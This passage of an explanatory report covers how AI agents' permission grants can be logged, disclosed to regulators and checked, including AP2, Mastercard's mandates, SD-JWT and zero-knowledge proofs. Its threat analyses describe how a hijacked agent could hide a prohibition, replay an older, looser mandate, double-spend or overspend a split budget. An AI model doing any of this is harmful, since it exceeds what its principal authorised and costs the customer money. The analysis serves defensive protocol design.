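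It is unsettled how far these rules apply to AI agents. Racioppi models his grants on the mandate of Italian civil law, under which one person acts in another's name, and acknowledges that courts haven't confirmed this reading. The technical evidence would still have some legal weight. Under the EU's eIDAS regulation on electronic signatures, courts presume that a timestamp from an approved provider is accurate and that nobody has altered the data since, so the retailer's opponent would have to prove otherwise.

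Courts can usually order a party to produce documents. Rule 34 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers documents in the party's "possession, custody, or control". An encrypted grant falls within such an order if the party can decrypt it. If nobody kept the key, the judge can draw conclusions from the missing key but can't read the grant.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act contains the most detailed rules on logs, but they cover only systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess loan applicants. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use.

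Article 12 doesn't require a record of who permitted an action. It specifies what logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Racioppi reads the article as calling for logs whose completeness and integrity a company can demonstrate. Such logs would be good evidence, but the article's text doesn't require a company to demonstrate either property.

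Article 19 requires the provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name, to keep the logs it controls. Article 26 puts the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If the catalogue agent were high-risk, the retailer might have lawfully deleted the record of a January export by the time a customer complained about it in September.

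Under Article 74, providers must give market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, full access to documentation and development data, as far as the authorities need it for their tasks. Authorities can obtain source code only when other checks have failed or proved insufficient. Article 21 requires providers to hand over logs on a reasoned request. However, the deployer or its login system holds most permission grants. Article 74 extends general market surveillance powers to deployers too, so an authority could ask the retailer for relevant documents, although the Act does not mention permission grants by name.

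In return, Article 78 requires the authorities to keep information confidential. They must protect trade secrets, request only strictly necessary data, secure it, and delete it once they no longer need it. These duties address much of the concern that a regulator's copy of a grant might leak.

Most of these provisions don't apply yet. A regulation amending the Act postponed the high-risk rules. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The law firm VdA says the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products or serving as their safety components. The duties in Articles 12, 19 and 26 start on these dates, but Article 78 has applied since August 2025. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendments also give a larger enforcement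 role to the AI Office, the European Commission's body for AI.

The retailer's export agent probably wouldn't be high-risk even then. The data protection authority has the most useful power over it. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, the authority can order a company to provide any information the authority needs for its tasks. This power already applies, and it covers a grant as much as any other record.

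Banks face a further law, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. After a major technical incident, a bank must notify its authority within four hours of classifying the incident as major and within 24 hours of detecting it. It must then send an intermediate report at 72 hours and a final report with the root cause at one month. Hasbini gives the example of a bank whose mortgage agent recommended a loan that later set off a fraud alert. The bank's logs show which services ran, but not what authority the agent had at each step. He concludes that DORA, the AI Act and the EU's cybersecurity directive NIS2 all require a cryptographic chain of receipts. None of the three laws mentions such a chain, and a bank with good ordinary records could meet the same deadlines. His argument is stronger as a practical warning, because four hours is very little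 time to collect records from several companies.

### What the FCA expects of agents that move money

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, and its regulators apply existing law. The FCA and the regulators for competition, privacy and communications said on 30 October that existing law applies to personal agents, in a joint statement, the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). On 24 November the FCA published its own expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026).

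Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that financial firms must show that they understand how much autonomy their AI systems have, what risks those systems create and which controls they need. The controls must manage the risks "in real time and in stress situations". According to *AI Agent Governance*, a guide on Policy Authority's compliance software site, senior managers must take "reasonable steps" to understand the risks and provide effective oversight. Buying the agent from another company doesn't transfer any of this responsibility.

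A written policy would hardly satisfy these expectations. Policy Authority suggests a register of what each agent may access, decide and do, along with matching technical limits and regular tests of the procedure for stopping the agent. This is one vendor's interpretation, but it follows fairly directly from the FCA's wording, since a firm can't show how much autonomy an agent has without a record of its permissions. A bank that runs its own agents and follows this suggestion would have grants for all of them that at least its own staff could read.

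The harder case is a customer who sends their own agent to the bank. Albu reports that firms should find a way to recognise an agent, check what the customer has consented to, and determine what the agent may do. They should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent orders, and what liabilities would follow. The FCA's separate guidance for consumers describes several ways to give an agent authority, such as approving each transaction or setting limits in advance (Business Quarter, *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI*, 2026). If the customer approves each transaction, the bank can look for evidence that they approved the payment, but if they set limits in advance, it needs evidence about a grant they may have signed weeks earlier.

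A proof that a £300 payment falls within a hidden grant would show the bank that the agent may make that payment. It might not satisfy a regulator who asks whether the bank understands the risk. The bank wouldn't know whether the customer had set a limit of £300 or £30,000, and a bank that is supposed to avoid foreseeable harm to its customers might want to question the higher limit. Mills adds that a firm that can't tell who would bear a loss will probably insist on its own confirmation from the customer at each step. The customer would then gain little from setting limits in advance.

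The FCA hasn't settled what counts as good evidence. Mills's recommendations include verifiable grants that state their scope, limits and means of revocation, and standards for how firms show that their controls work. He proposes testing whether an action falls within a "valid, live and properly scoped delegation of authority", which corresponds closely to validity and scope. He thinks regulators and consumers need to know what an agent did, on what authority and with what result. The FCA decides which recommendations to adopt. In October it announced plans for a framework covering agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

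The FCA's power to demand documents is much firmer. Section 165 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets it require information and documents from the firms it authorises, and section 166 lets it order a report by an outside expert. An agent's developer may not be authorised. But Stan (2026) points out in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* that a company can't avoid authorisation by calling itself a technology provider once its agent moves money or arranges borrowing. Once authorised, the company comes under section 165. If the developer keeps the only readable copy of its users' grants, this may be the FCA's most direct way to get them.

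Financial firms also report suspicious transactions to the authorities without being asked. Those reports are about the transaction and the customer, so an agent's permission grant would be at most supporting evidence.

### American state laws look at developers

American laws on advanced AI govern the safety practices of the companies that develop the models and do not require disclosure of individual permission grants. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The retailer's export would fall far below the law's thresholds for deaths, injuries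 and damage.

SB 53's redaction rule is a useful model for confidential grants. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character and justification of each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted information for five years. If a similar rule covered grants, a relying party that received a partly hidden grant would know that something was missing and roughly why, and an investigator could ask for the original years later. The weakness is that the developer makes the first decision about what to redact.

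From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The auditors will examine how a developer manages the risks of its models. They could learn whether it monitors its own agents well, but they will have no reason to read the grants its customers issue.

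After a serious incident, an outside investigator may need to see far more than the permission grant. For its August 2026 report on OpenAI's agents, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how the agents reasoned and worked with one another, as well as what they did. METR has no legal power to make a company hand over such records, so this kind of investigation depends on the company's consent.

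## What can each party check when it sees only part of a grant?

A company that opens a commitment to a whole grant reveals every line, which is more than most parties to a purchase need to see. With selective disclosure, each entry has its own commitment, so the agent can open some entries and leave the rest closed. Each party can check the part it sees, but an outside checker may have to collect several parts before it can judge the whole transaction.

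### How selective disclosure works

Fett, Yasuda and Campbell (2025), in *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, define a common format for this, called SD-JWT, which is now an IETF proposed standard. Suppose a grant contains the entry "subscriptions: no", meaning that the agent may not sign its principal up for recurring payments. The format works as follows:

1. The issuer draws a random salt and combines it with the entry's name and value: (salt, "subscriptions", "no"). Every entry gets its own salt, which should have at least 128 random bits.
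2. The issuer hashes this triple and writes the hash into the grant in place of the entry. It also shuffles the hashes so that their order reveals nothing.
3. The issuer signs the grant, which now consists of hashes and a few entries that everyone may read. It gives the holder, here the agent, the signed grant and all the triples.
4. To show an entry to a shop, the agent sends the signed grant and the triple for that entry.
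5. The shop checks the signature, hashes the triple and looks for the result in the signed grant. If the agent had changed "no" to "yes", the hash wouldn't match and the shop would have to reject the grant. The shop ignores every hash for which it has no triple.

Without the salt, a shop could hash "subscriptions: yes" and "subscriptions: no" and see which result appears in the grant. A spending limit would be hardly safer, because an ordinary laptop can hash all 100,000 whole-cent amounts up to $1,000 in under a second. With a 128-bit salt, the shop would have to test each guess with up to 2¹²⁸ salts, which no computer can do. Each entry needs its own salt because the agent reveals the salt along with the entry, and the shop could use a shared salt to guess the hidden entries.

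The hash conceals the entry's name as well as its value, so the shop doesn't learn that the grant has a rule on subscriptions. But the shop can count the hashes. If a bank adds an extra entry only for customers who are repaying debts, a shop that counts nine hashes instead of eight learns something about the customer's finances. Fett and colleagues recommend adding decoys, which are hashes of random numbers that correspond to no entry. The bank could put one in the grant of each customer who isn't repaying debts, so that every grant has nine hashes. The shop can't tell a decoy from the hash of an entry that the agent has chosen to hide.

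Some entries must stay visible, because a shop that can't see the expiry date might accept an expired grant. The standard forbids issuers from making an entry hideable if it is critical to the grant's validity. Its examples include the issuer's name, the intended recipient, the start and expiry dates, and the holder's public key. Verifiers must also insist on seeing the entries they need, since an issuer may not have followed the rule.

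The issuer's signature doesn't cover which triples the agent chooses to send. A gateway that carries the grant could drop a triple, and the rest would still pass the shop's checks. To prevent this, the shop can require the agent to sign the exact set it is sending, together with the shop's name and a one-time number. This also stops a dishonest shop from reusing the grant elsewhere, as long as the next shop requires such a signature too.

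### Buying a pair of sneakers

Version 0.2 of AP2, the payment protocol that Google created, uses SD-JWT for its grants, which it calls mandates. In its documentation's running example, a customer wants limited-edition gold sneakers in women's size 9. She allows her agent to spend up to $200 on one pair within the next hour, and the agent finds a pair for $199.

The customer approves these limits on a screen that no language model controls, and then leaves the agent to shop. Her approval produces two "open" mandates, which aren't yet tied to a particular order. The open checkout mandate in AP2's *Checkout Mandate* lists the shoe, the quantity and one permitted merchant, but no price limit. The open payment mandate in AP2's *Payment Mandate* contains the ceiling of 20,000 cents, the permitted payee, and a hash that ties it to the checkout mandate. Both contain the agent's public key, so nobody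 else can use them.

When the agent has filled its cart, the merchant signs the order. The agent then signs two "closed" mandates, which apply the open ones to this order, and the protocol distributes the four documents like this:

- The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, receives the two payment mandates. It checks that $199 is within the ceiling and that the payee is on the list, and then releases a payment token. The card network may make the same checks.
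- The merchant receives the two checkout mandates and the token. It checks that the shoe and its own name are among the revealed entries, and that the order is the one it signed.
- The merchant's payment processor receives the token from the merchant and checks the payment mandates inside it.

None of these parties checks the whole grant. The merchant relies on the payment companies to enforce the ceiling. The payment companies know the price and the payee but not what the agent is buying, so they would approve $199 for anything in the shop. Each half of the grant is enough for the party that receives it. Someone who later obtains both halves can match them, because both closed mandates contain the same hash of the merchant's signed order.

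A payment company might try to work out the order from this hash by hashing every likely order from the shop's catalogue. AP2 therefore requires the merchant either to use a signature method that adds fresh randomness or to include a salt in the order.

Despite this division, the merchant can sometimes see the ceiling. In AP2's example flow, the payment token passes through the merchant's systems with the payment mandates inside, so the merchant can read the ceiling unless the credential provider has encrypted the token for the processor. AP2 also lets one company play several roles, so a merchant that processes its own payments, as a large retailer may, receives both halves and sees the ceiling even if the token is encrypted. By then it has signed an order at $199 and can't raise that price. But it could reject the purchase and quote a higher price, or remember the limit for the customer's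 next visit, so the customer's bargaining position depends on how the merchant has organised its business.

### Mastercard's three layers

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a draft specification for agent purchases, makes a similar division. It also uses SD-JWT, and the FIDO Alliance, the industry body that now hosts AP2's development, describes it as compatible with AP2. A purchase in the customer's absence has three layers:

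| Layer | Who signs it | Main contents | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity | The credential provider | The customer's email address, the last four digits of her card, her device's public key | About a year |
| 2. Limits | The customer's device | What the agent may buy and pay, the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3. Purchase | The agent | The final order and payment, in two halves | About five minutes |

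In Mastercard's example, the customer asks for a racket and some balls for under $300 from Tennis Warehouse. Her device signs these limits in the second layer. The agent then chooses the products, signs the third layer, and sends the payment half to the card network and the checkout half to the merchant. Both halves contain the same hash, which links them, as in AP2. If the customer approves the final order herself, her device signs that exact order and there is no third layer.

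The designs differ in who signs for the customer. In Verifiable Intent, the customer's own device signs the limits, and the first layer ties that device to her card. AP2 allows a similar arrangement, but it also lets the company that provides the agent sign on her behalf, and its sneaker example uses such a company's key. If the customer says she never approved the purchase, that company's signature shows only that it vouched for her approval. A court would want other evidence of what she saw on the screen.

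Under Verifiable Intent, parties verify the amount, payee and merchant at the time of purchase, but not details such as brand, colour and size, which are for information only. An agent that bought the right racket in the wrong colour would probably pass the automatic checks, though the customer could use her signed description in a complaint. AP2's sneaker example avoids this problem for shoe size by including the size in the product identifier, which the merchant compares with the permitted items.

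### Why hiding a prohibition is dangerous

Suppose the customer permits three merchants and the agent reveals only the one it is buying from. The payment company ignores the hashes of the other two and sees a list with one name. This is harmless because a shorter list of permissions allows less. If the agent reveals no name, the payee isn't on the visible list and the check fails.

Suppose instead that the customer has listed three merchants the agent must avoid, and attackers who have taken over the agent make it buy from one of them and hide that merchant's name. The payment company sees only the other two names on the list, so it approves the payment. The hash of the hidden name is still in the signed grant, but the payment company ignores it, as the SD-JWT rules specify.

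Let A be the set of permitted merchants, F the set of forbidden ones, and R the entries that the agent reveals. With a list of permissions, the verifier accepts merchant m if m ∈ R. Since R ⊆ A, the customer has permitted every merchant that the verifier accepts. With a list of prohibitions, the verifier accepts m if m ∉ R, so it accepts every merchant in F that the agent left out.

A spending limit of $200 works like a prohibition because it forbids every higher price. The entry "subscriptions: no" is also a prohibition, and if the agent can hide it, a shop that sells subscriptions sees no rule against them. The issuer could instead write "subscriptions: yes" into the grants that allow them, and verifiers could treat anything a grant doesn't mention as forbidden. The agent would then gain nothing by hiding the entry.

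AP2's sneaker mandates follow this principle. Anyone who opens the payment mandate can read the ceiling, and only the entries in the lists of items, merchants and payees have their own hashes. Verifiers must treat any kind of limit they don't recognise as failed, but that rule doesn't help with a limit they never see. AP2 lets developers define new kinds of limit and specify which fields the agent may hide, so a carelessly designed list of forbidden merchants would let the agent hide the entry that forbids its purchase. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* adds that verifiers receive only the limits relevant to a purchase. Developers would be wise to let agents withhold entries within a list on that basis, but never a whole limit.

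A verifier could also refuse any list of prohibitions that contains an unopened hash, but it would then refuse honest grants that contain decoys, which AP2 allows. It is simpler for the issuer to keep every prohibition visible.

### The agent chooses what to reveal

AP2 treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, yet lets it choose which entries to reveal. If the agent can hide only permissions, an attacker who controls it can't exceed the grant by choosing what to reveal, but can still use that choice against the customer in other ways.

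A hijacked agent could send the shop every triple it has, including the names of rival shops and the other shoes that the customer would accept. The issuer's signature would still be valid. The agent's signature proves that nobody altered the set of triples in transit, but not that the agent chose the right ones. AP2 requires the agent to reveal only what the verifier needs, but the shop has no reason to report an agent that reveals too much. The agent also has access to the $200 ceiling and could reveal it while negotiating.

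The agent also chooses which mandate to present. Suppose the customer first allowed $250 for the sneakers, then approved a new mandate lowering the limit to $200. If the older mandate hasn't expired and nobody has revoked it, a hijacked agent can present that one and pay $240, and the payment company would find nothing wrong. AP2 recommends giving each mandate the shortest lifetime that still lets the agent finish its task. This makes the misuse less likely, but the risk remains for long searches because their mandates must stay valid longer.

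Developers can take some of these decisions away from the language model. AP2 already requires ordinary, predictable code for all verification, and it suggests that such code could check each closed mandate before the agent's key signs it. The same code could choose the mandate and the entries to reveal. AP2 also mentions a possible query language that verifiers would use to request the entries they need. This would make the choice more consistent, but a shop could request more than it needs, so somebody would still have to limit the requests.

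### Who can check a total budget?

Most limits apply to one purchase at a time, and a verifier can check them from the documents for that purchase. A total budget is harder. AP2 gives the example of a $1,000 budget for a mandate that an agent may use repeatedly. A new payment x is within a budget B only if

x + (the sum of all earlier payments under the mandate) ≤ B

so the verifier has to know about every earlier payment. A company that knows about only some of them calculates too small a sum and may approve a payment that breaks the budget.

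This could easily happen. In another AP2 example, the customer allows her agent to pay either by card or from an account on UPI, India's instant payment system. Suppose different companies handle the two and don't share records. The agent spends $900 by card and then $900 from the account. Each company sees $900 against a budget of $1,000 and approves, although the agent has spent $1,800 in total. With n companies that each see only their own payments, the agent can spend up to n times the budget. The merchants can't stop this either, since each sees only its own sales.

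The same problem can affect a mandate meant for one purchase. A hijacked agent could use the $200 sneaker mandate for two $199 orders at almost the same time. AP2 forbids this, but the rule binds the agent, which attackers may control. Payment companies may reject overlapping mandates, though AP2 doesn't require them to. If one company handles both payments and keeps a list of used mandates, it can easily refuse the second.

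There are several ways to enforce a total budget, each with a drawback. The customer could route every payment through one provider, which would then see all her spending. She could divide the budget in advance, with $500 for the card and $500 for the account, but then her agent couldn't buy something for $700. The companies could also report each payment to a shared ledger, but whoever runs it would learn when and how much the customer spends, even if they didn't learn what she bought. Asking the agent to report its own total wouldn't help, since a hijacked agent could report a false one.

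Even a company that sees every payment has to read the figures correctly. The sneaker mandate gives its ceiling in cents, while AP2's budget example gives the amount as 1000.00. One of AP2's price-range examples has a maximum of 100.50 in a field the same documentation defines as a whole number of cents. If two verifiers interpret such a field differently, their limits will differ by a factor of 100.

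An auditor who checks the budget afterwards faces the same difficulty as the payment companies, because one missing receipt can hide overspending. Banking supervisors face a similar problem when a customer's debts are spread across several banks.

### Collecting the evidence after a dispute

If the customer complains that she never authorised the sneakers, an adjudicator such as the card network could compare the two halves, as AP2 describes. The adjudicator would verify the signatures and limits in the mandates, recompute the hash of the merchant's order and confirm that both closed mandates refer to it. It would also check the signed receipts from the merchant and the processor, each of which contains a hash of the mandate it answers. If everything matches, the documents are good evidence of what the customer approved and what each company saw.

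First the adjudicator has to obtain the documents. The merchant or the agent can supply the checkout half, and the agent or one of the payment companies can supply the payment half. But AP2 doesn't specify how long these parties must keep the documents, how an adjudicator retrieves them or what procedure a dispute follows. AP2's designers say it would be very useful to have an automatic way to fetch the checkout mandate using the shared hash as the search key, but they haven't specified one.

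In their privacy advice for SD-JWT, Fett and colleagues recommend that issuers and verifiers not store signed grants or their triples after use, because a thief could prove to anyone that the stolen data was genuine. They allow exceptions for strong needs such as legal audit requirements. According to AP2, dispute resolution will require storing mandates with their triples. A merchant that followed the general advice would delete the evidence needed in a dispute, so a contract or a regulator has to set a retention period. If every copy of the order disappears, the hash in the payment mandate still identifies the order, but nobody can recover its contents.

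AP2 defines five roles: the shopping agent, the credential provider, the merchant, the merchant's payment processor and the trusted approval screen. None is an auditor or a regulator. Other parties can receive the mandates through separate agreements, which AP2 doesn't cover. A financial regulator would therefore have to use its ordinary legal powers. It could obtain the ceiling, the price and the payee from an authorised payment company. To learn what the agent bought, it would also need the merchant's half, which is harder to obtain because merchants usually aren't financial firms.

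Some information may be missing from both companies' records. If the customer permitted three merchants and the agent revealed one, the shop and the payment companies hold only hashes for the other two. The regulator would have to get the triples for those two from the agent's provider, or from whoever signed the mandate if they kept a copy. If everyone has deleted the salts, the regulator can't recover the entries from the hashes by guessing.

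### A partial view made for regulators

*Selective Disclosure for Succession Receipts* (Sabey, 2026) gives regulators their own view of a succession receipt, which is a signed record of a completed handover of authority from one agent to its successor. The proposal is an Internet-Draft that Sabey submitted as an individual in July 2026. A receipt has seven parts, which cover the outgoing agent, the new agent, the finding that the handover was legitimate, the obligations and commitments that pass to the new agent, the governing rules or "constitution", and a link to a ledger. It also contains the recorded events that support these parts.

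The issuer makes a salted commitment to every part and every event, and signs them all together. Each audience then receives the signed commitments and some of the contents. The "regulator" view shows the finding of legitimacy, the part on the constitution, the ledger link, and the events behind them (such as the approval), which contain only opaque identifiers. It withholds the parties, the scope of the authority, the reasons for any revocations, and the identifiers of the obligations and commitments that pass to the new agent. Sabey describes this view as suitable for an auditor who is entitled to the governance facts but not to business details.

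This view gives limited answers to the six questions an outside checker may need to ask:

| Question | What the regulator view provides |
|---|---|
| Existence | The issuer's signed statement that the handover took place, with a time that the issuer supplied |
| Validity | A genuine signature and evidence of approval, but little about revocations and nothing about what happened later |
| Scope | No answer, because the view withholds the scope of the authority |
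| Completeness | The number of withheld items in this receipt, but no sign of other receipts |
| Merit | Some evidence about the approval process, but not whether the authority was lawful or prudent |
| Responsibility | The issuer's identity, but not which agents were involved |

Suppose a bank's trading agent hands over to a new one, which then loses €30 million on a product the bank has never traded. With the regulator view, the supervisor can confirm that someone approved the handover under the bank's rules, but can't tell whether the new agent had permission to trade that product, or even which agent received the authority. The view would be more useful for routinely checking that every handover was approved. Sabey expects organisations to adapt the views to their own records, so a regulator could insist on one that includes the scope of the permission.

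Some features of the design would help an investigator. Every receipt has commitments for all seven parts, even when a part is empty, so the issuer can't pass off a missing part as a hidden one. The regulator can see how much the view withholds, demand the rest, and check it against the original commitments. Anyone who opens every part can test the whole receipt for contradictions. Sabey leaves out decoys because a commitment that nobody can open would make it impossible to tell whether the receipt was complete.

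The verification program also reports a separate result for each part, and marks a part as "grounded" only if the visible events fully support it. This is sensible because a receipt can pass verification even when its visible contents prove almost nothing. If a regulator's software displayed only a green tick, the regulator would not see which parts were grounded.

### Comparing views with other parties

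Recipients can link their views of a grant even if the views have no visible entry in common. Every copy of an SD-JWT grant contains the same hashes and the same signature, so two shops that compare their copies can tell that they dealt with the same customer. A regulator and a business partner with different views of one of Sabey's receipts can match them too, and if the partner's view names the agents, the regulator then learns the names. Sabey's format also doesn't bind a view to its recipient, so the partner can forward its copy to anyone.

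An issuer can make linking harder by giving the agent a batch of grants with the same contents but fresh salts and keys, and with rounded or randomised dates. The agent then uses a different grant for each shop. Fett and colleagues point out that this doesn't protect the customer from the issuer, which can recognise its own signature if a shop sends back its copy of the grant. A state that issues credentials could require shops by law to send these copies back.

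In payments, AP2 and Verifiable Intent deliberately link the merchant's half of a purchase to the payment half through a shared hash, and the agent's public key appears in both. A regulator with legal access to both halves can reconstruct much of the purchase, but a merchant and a payment company could do the same by pooling their records, without asking the customer. If an agent uses one key for many purchases, different merchants can track it across those purchases, so a new key for each task would better protect privacy.

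Pooling the views doesn't open an entry that nobody has revealed. The table shows what each party sees before anyone pools records or uses legal powers:

| Party | What it sees | What it doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent in AP2 or Verifiable Intent | All the limits it works under | Full card details |
| Merchant in AP2 | The order, the price, and its own entry on the permitted list | The ceiling, if the payment token is encrypted, and any other permitted merchants |
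| Credential provider, network and processor in AP2 | The ceiling, the price, the payee and the payment method | The items in the order |
| AP2 merchant that processes its own payments | Both halves, including the ceiling | List entries that the agent didn't reveal |
| Merchant in Verifiable Intent | The final order and the limits that apply to it | The payment half |
| Card network in Verifiable Intent | The final payment and the limits that apply to it | The checkout half |
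| Regulator or auditor in AP2 or Verifiable Intent | Nothing, since neither design sends it anything | Both halves |
| Regulator with Sabey's view | The approval, the governing rules, the ledger link and the date | The agents, the scope of their authority and the reasons for revocations |

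## Can an agent prove it stayed within a grant that stays secret?

Selective disclosure can hide the entries in a grant that a verifier doesn't need, but a payment company that enforces a spending limit still has to read the limit. A zero-knowledge proof could let the company check that a payment is within the limit without seeing the limit.

### What the agent has to prove

A school lets its agent buy a second-hand piano for up to $700 from any of three dealers, between Monday at 9:00 and Friday at 17:00. On Wednesday the agent orders a piano for $640 from one of them. Write the grant as G = (L, t₀, t₁, R), where L is the ceiling, t₀ and t₁ are the start and end of the time window, and R is the list of permitted recipients. The dealer has the school's signed commitment to this grant, c = H(s ‖ G), where s is the salt. For a payment of x dollars at time t to recipient r, the agent proves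 that it knows a G and an s for which

c = H(s ‖ G) ∧ x ≤ L ∧ t₀ ≤ t ≤ t₁ ∧ r ∈ R

where ∧ means "and". The commitment c and the action (x, t, r) are the public input, which the dealer can read. The grant G and the salt s are the hidden input. A valid proof shows the dealer that $640 is within the ceiling, that the order is in time and that the dealer is on the list. It doesn't reveal the ceiling, the deadline or the names of the other two dealers. The condition on c stops the agent from making up a more generous grant for the occasion.

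The program that produces the proof needs the statement written as a circuit, a fixed set of equations on whole numbers. To prove an inequality such as x ≤ L, the agent computes the difference L − x, here 60, writes it in binary and proves that every digit is 0 or 1. If the price were above the ceiling, the difference would be negative, and no row of binary digits adds up to a negative number. For the list of dealers, the school hashes the names in pairs, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single hash remains. The agent proves that a chain of hashes leads from the dealer's name to that last hash. For a list of 1,000 names, the chain is only ten hashes long.

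American Express' *Trust Without Disclosure* (2026) uses a well-known story to explain how a proof can convince someone without revealing the secret. Peggy claims to know the password to a door that connects two passages in a cave. She walks down one passage while Victor looks away, and he then calls out which passage she must return by. Without the password, she would be in the right passage only half the time. Her chance of passing 20 rounds by luck is therefore less than one in a million, yet Victor never hears the password. An agent can avoid repeated rounds with the dealer by computing unpredictable challenges from a hash of the statement. If that hash also covers the order number and a one-time number from the dealer, nobody can reuse the proof for another order.

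### Seven checks on one email

*Authorization Without Disclosure* extends this idea from a single payment to a whole delegation chain. Hasbini, an independent researcher, developed the design alone and was still building a reference implementation when he published it in May 2026.

In his example, a bank compliance officer called Alice authorizes two AI agents for 24 hours, starting at 16:00. A triage agent operated by an outside company may read her inbox and forward urgent emails from the chief executive to an assistant agent, which may add meetings to her calendar. The grant forbids forwarding any email tagged as confidential. Alice signs a hash of the grant with a hardware key. The operator keeps the text and puts the hash in a transparency log, an append-only public record in which others can detect changes.

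At 16:42 the chief executive sends an urgent email. Before the triage agent can forward it, a checking program on the assistant agent's side has to establish seven conditions:

| Condition | In the example | How the program checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has revoked the grant | Alice hasn't cancelled it | Through the proof |
| The signatures are valid | Alice and the operator's server signed the hash | Directly |
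| The time is within the window | 16:42 falls within Alice's 24 hours | Through the proof |
| The action is within the scope | The grant covers forwarding urgent emails | Through the proof |
| Each hand-over narrows the authority | A later agent may only edit the calendar, for two hours | Through the proof |
| The agent has the approved instructions | The operator hasn't changed them since Alice signed | Through the proof |
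| The recipient's own policy allows the action | The email goes to an internal address | Directly |

The proof also covers the rule about confidential emails. The signatures stay outside the proof because checking a quantum-resistant signature inside it would take tens of seconds and several megabytes, according to the paper's technical companion, *AAC Construction Specification* (Hasbini, 2026).

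When the assistant agent passes the calendar work to a third agent, it has to prove that the new grant is narrower than Alice's original one. Comparing the new grant with the assistant agent's own wouldn't be enough, because an attacker who had taken over the assistant agent could misstate what its grant allowed.

The next morning, the bank's auditor retrieves six entries from the log, which record Alice's grant, the further grant, three actions and a revocation that Alice signed at 18:00. The entries include hashes, signatures and timestamps, along with each decision, a general reason for it and how long the check took. They also show which grant came from which, and whether the revocation reached the assistant agent. They don't reveal the subjects, text or recipients of the emails, the contents of the grants, or the agents' instructions.

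The audit is weaker than it could be. Hasbini has the auditor check the signature on every decision, but his audit steps don't include verifying the zero-knowledge proofs again. The auditor therefore has to trust whoever ran the checking program, although the auditor could verify the proofs independently if someone had kept them. The auditor also searches the log for Alice's agents by name, but the design puts an agent's identity in the hidden part of the grant. Hasbini acknowledges that a log with no violations may only mean that nobody recorded them.

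Hasbini gives the size of a proof as 50 to 150 kilobytes in one place and 100 to 200 in another. In the bank example, the agent takes about 0.81 seconds to produce a 142-kilobyte proof, though he calls these figures illustrative. The receiving side completes all seven checks in 40 to 60 milliseconds. That is fast enough for forwarding an email but not for an agent that makes thousands of requests a second. For such agents, he suggests checking once at the start of a session and again before any sensitive action.

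### What working prototypes have tested

For *Toward cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026) built a small working system. They hypothesize that a proof can tie together the agent, its specific request, the context and the fact that the request satisfies a policy, without revealing private details.

Their circuit has 531 equations. It checks that the agent knows the secret behind its public identifier, that its hidden plan matches a public hash, and that its private attributes satisfy a policy. A gateway then verifies the proof and separately rejects expired requests and reused one-time numbers. Over 20 runs on a desktop computer, producing a proof took 352 milliseconds on average and verifying it took 309. Both figures include program startup, so the cryptography itself is faster. A proof is 805 bytes.

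The researchers tried the system on seven test cases, and no independent expert has audited the circuit. They call their research agenda falsifiable but don't name a result that would refute the hypothesis. Their security definitions imply that the construction would fail if the gateway accepted a proof for a request that breaks the policy, one agent's proof from another agent, or a proof for one plan as permission for a different plan. Any of these failures would count against this prototype but wouldn't refute the hypothesis, which only says that such proofs are possible. To refute it, someone would have to show that the policies organisations need don't fit into circuits of a practical size, a question the researchers leave open.

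The prototype also came before the hypothesis. Its developers had already shown it at a security conference, so it illustrates their idea more than it tests it. The prototype leaves out the context entirely and doesn't tie a proof to a particular version of the policy, so the evidence mainly concerns the link between a proof, an agent and a plan.

*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) describes a faster prototype, which produces a 608-byte proof in 6.2 milliseconds and verifies it in 1.0. In its main test, a trading agent proved that a client's order of $7.35 million was under a cap of $10 million without revealing the amount. The cap is public and the amount is secret, the reverse of the piano purchase, but the arithmetic works both ways because the proof concerns only the difference between the two numbers. An agent with a $12.5 million order couldn't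 obtain a proof, and all 2,000 attempts to forge part of one failed. Gopalakrishna treats those attempts as a check of the software, since the security depends on the mathematics.

dvelton's *AgentProof*, a small demonstration on the code-sharing site GitHub, comes closest to a hidden grant. Both the policy and the log of the agent's actions stay hidden, and the verifier learns only whether they match. Its setup isn't safe for real use, and a valid proof doesn't show that the agent ever consulted the policy while it worked.

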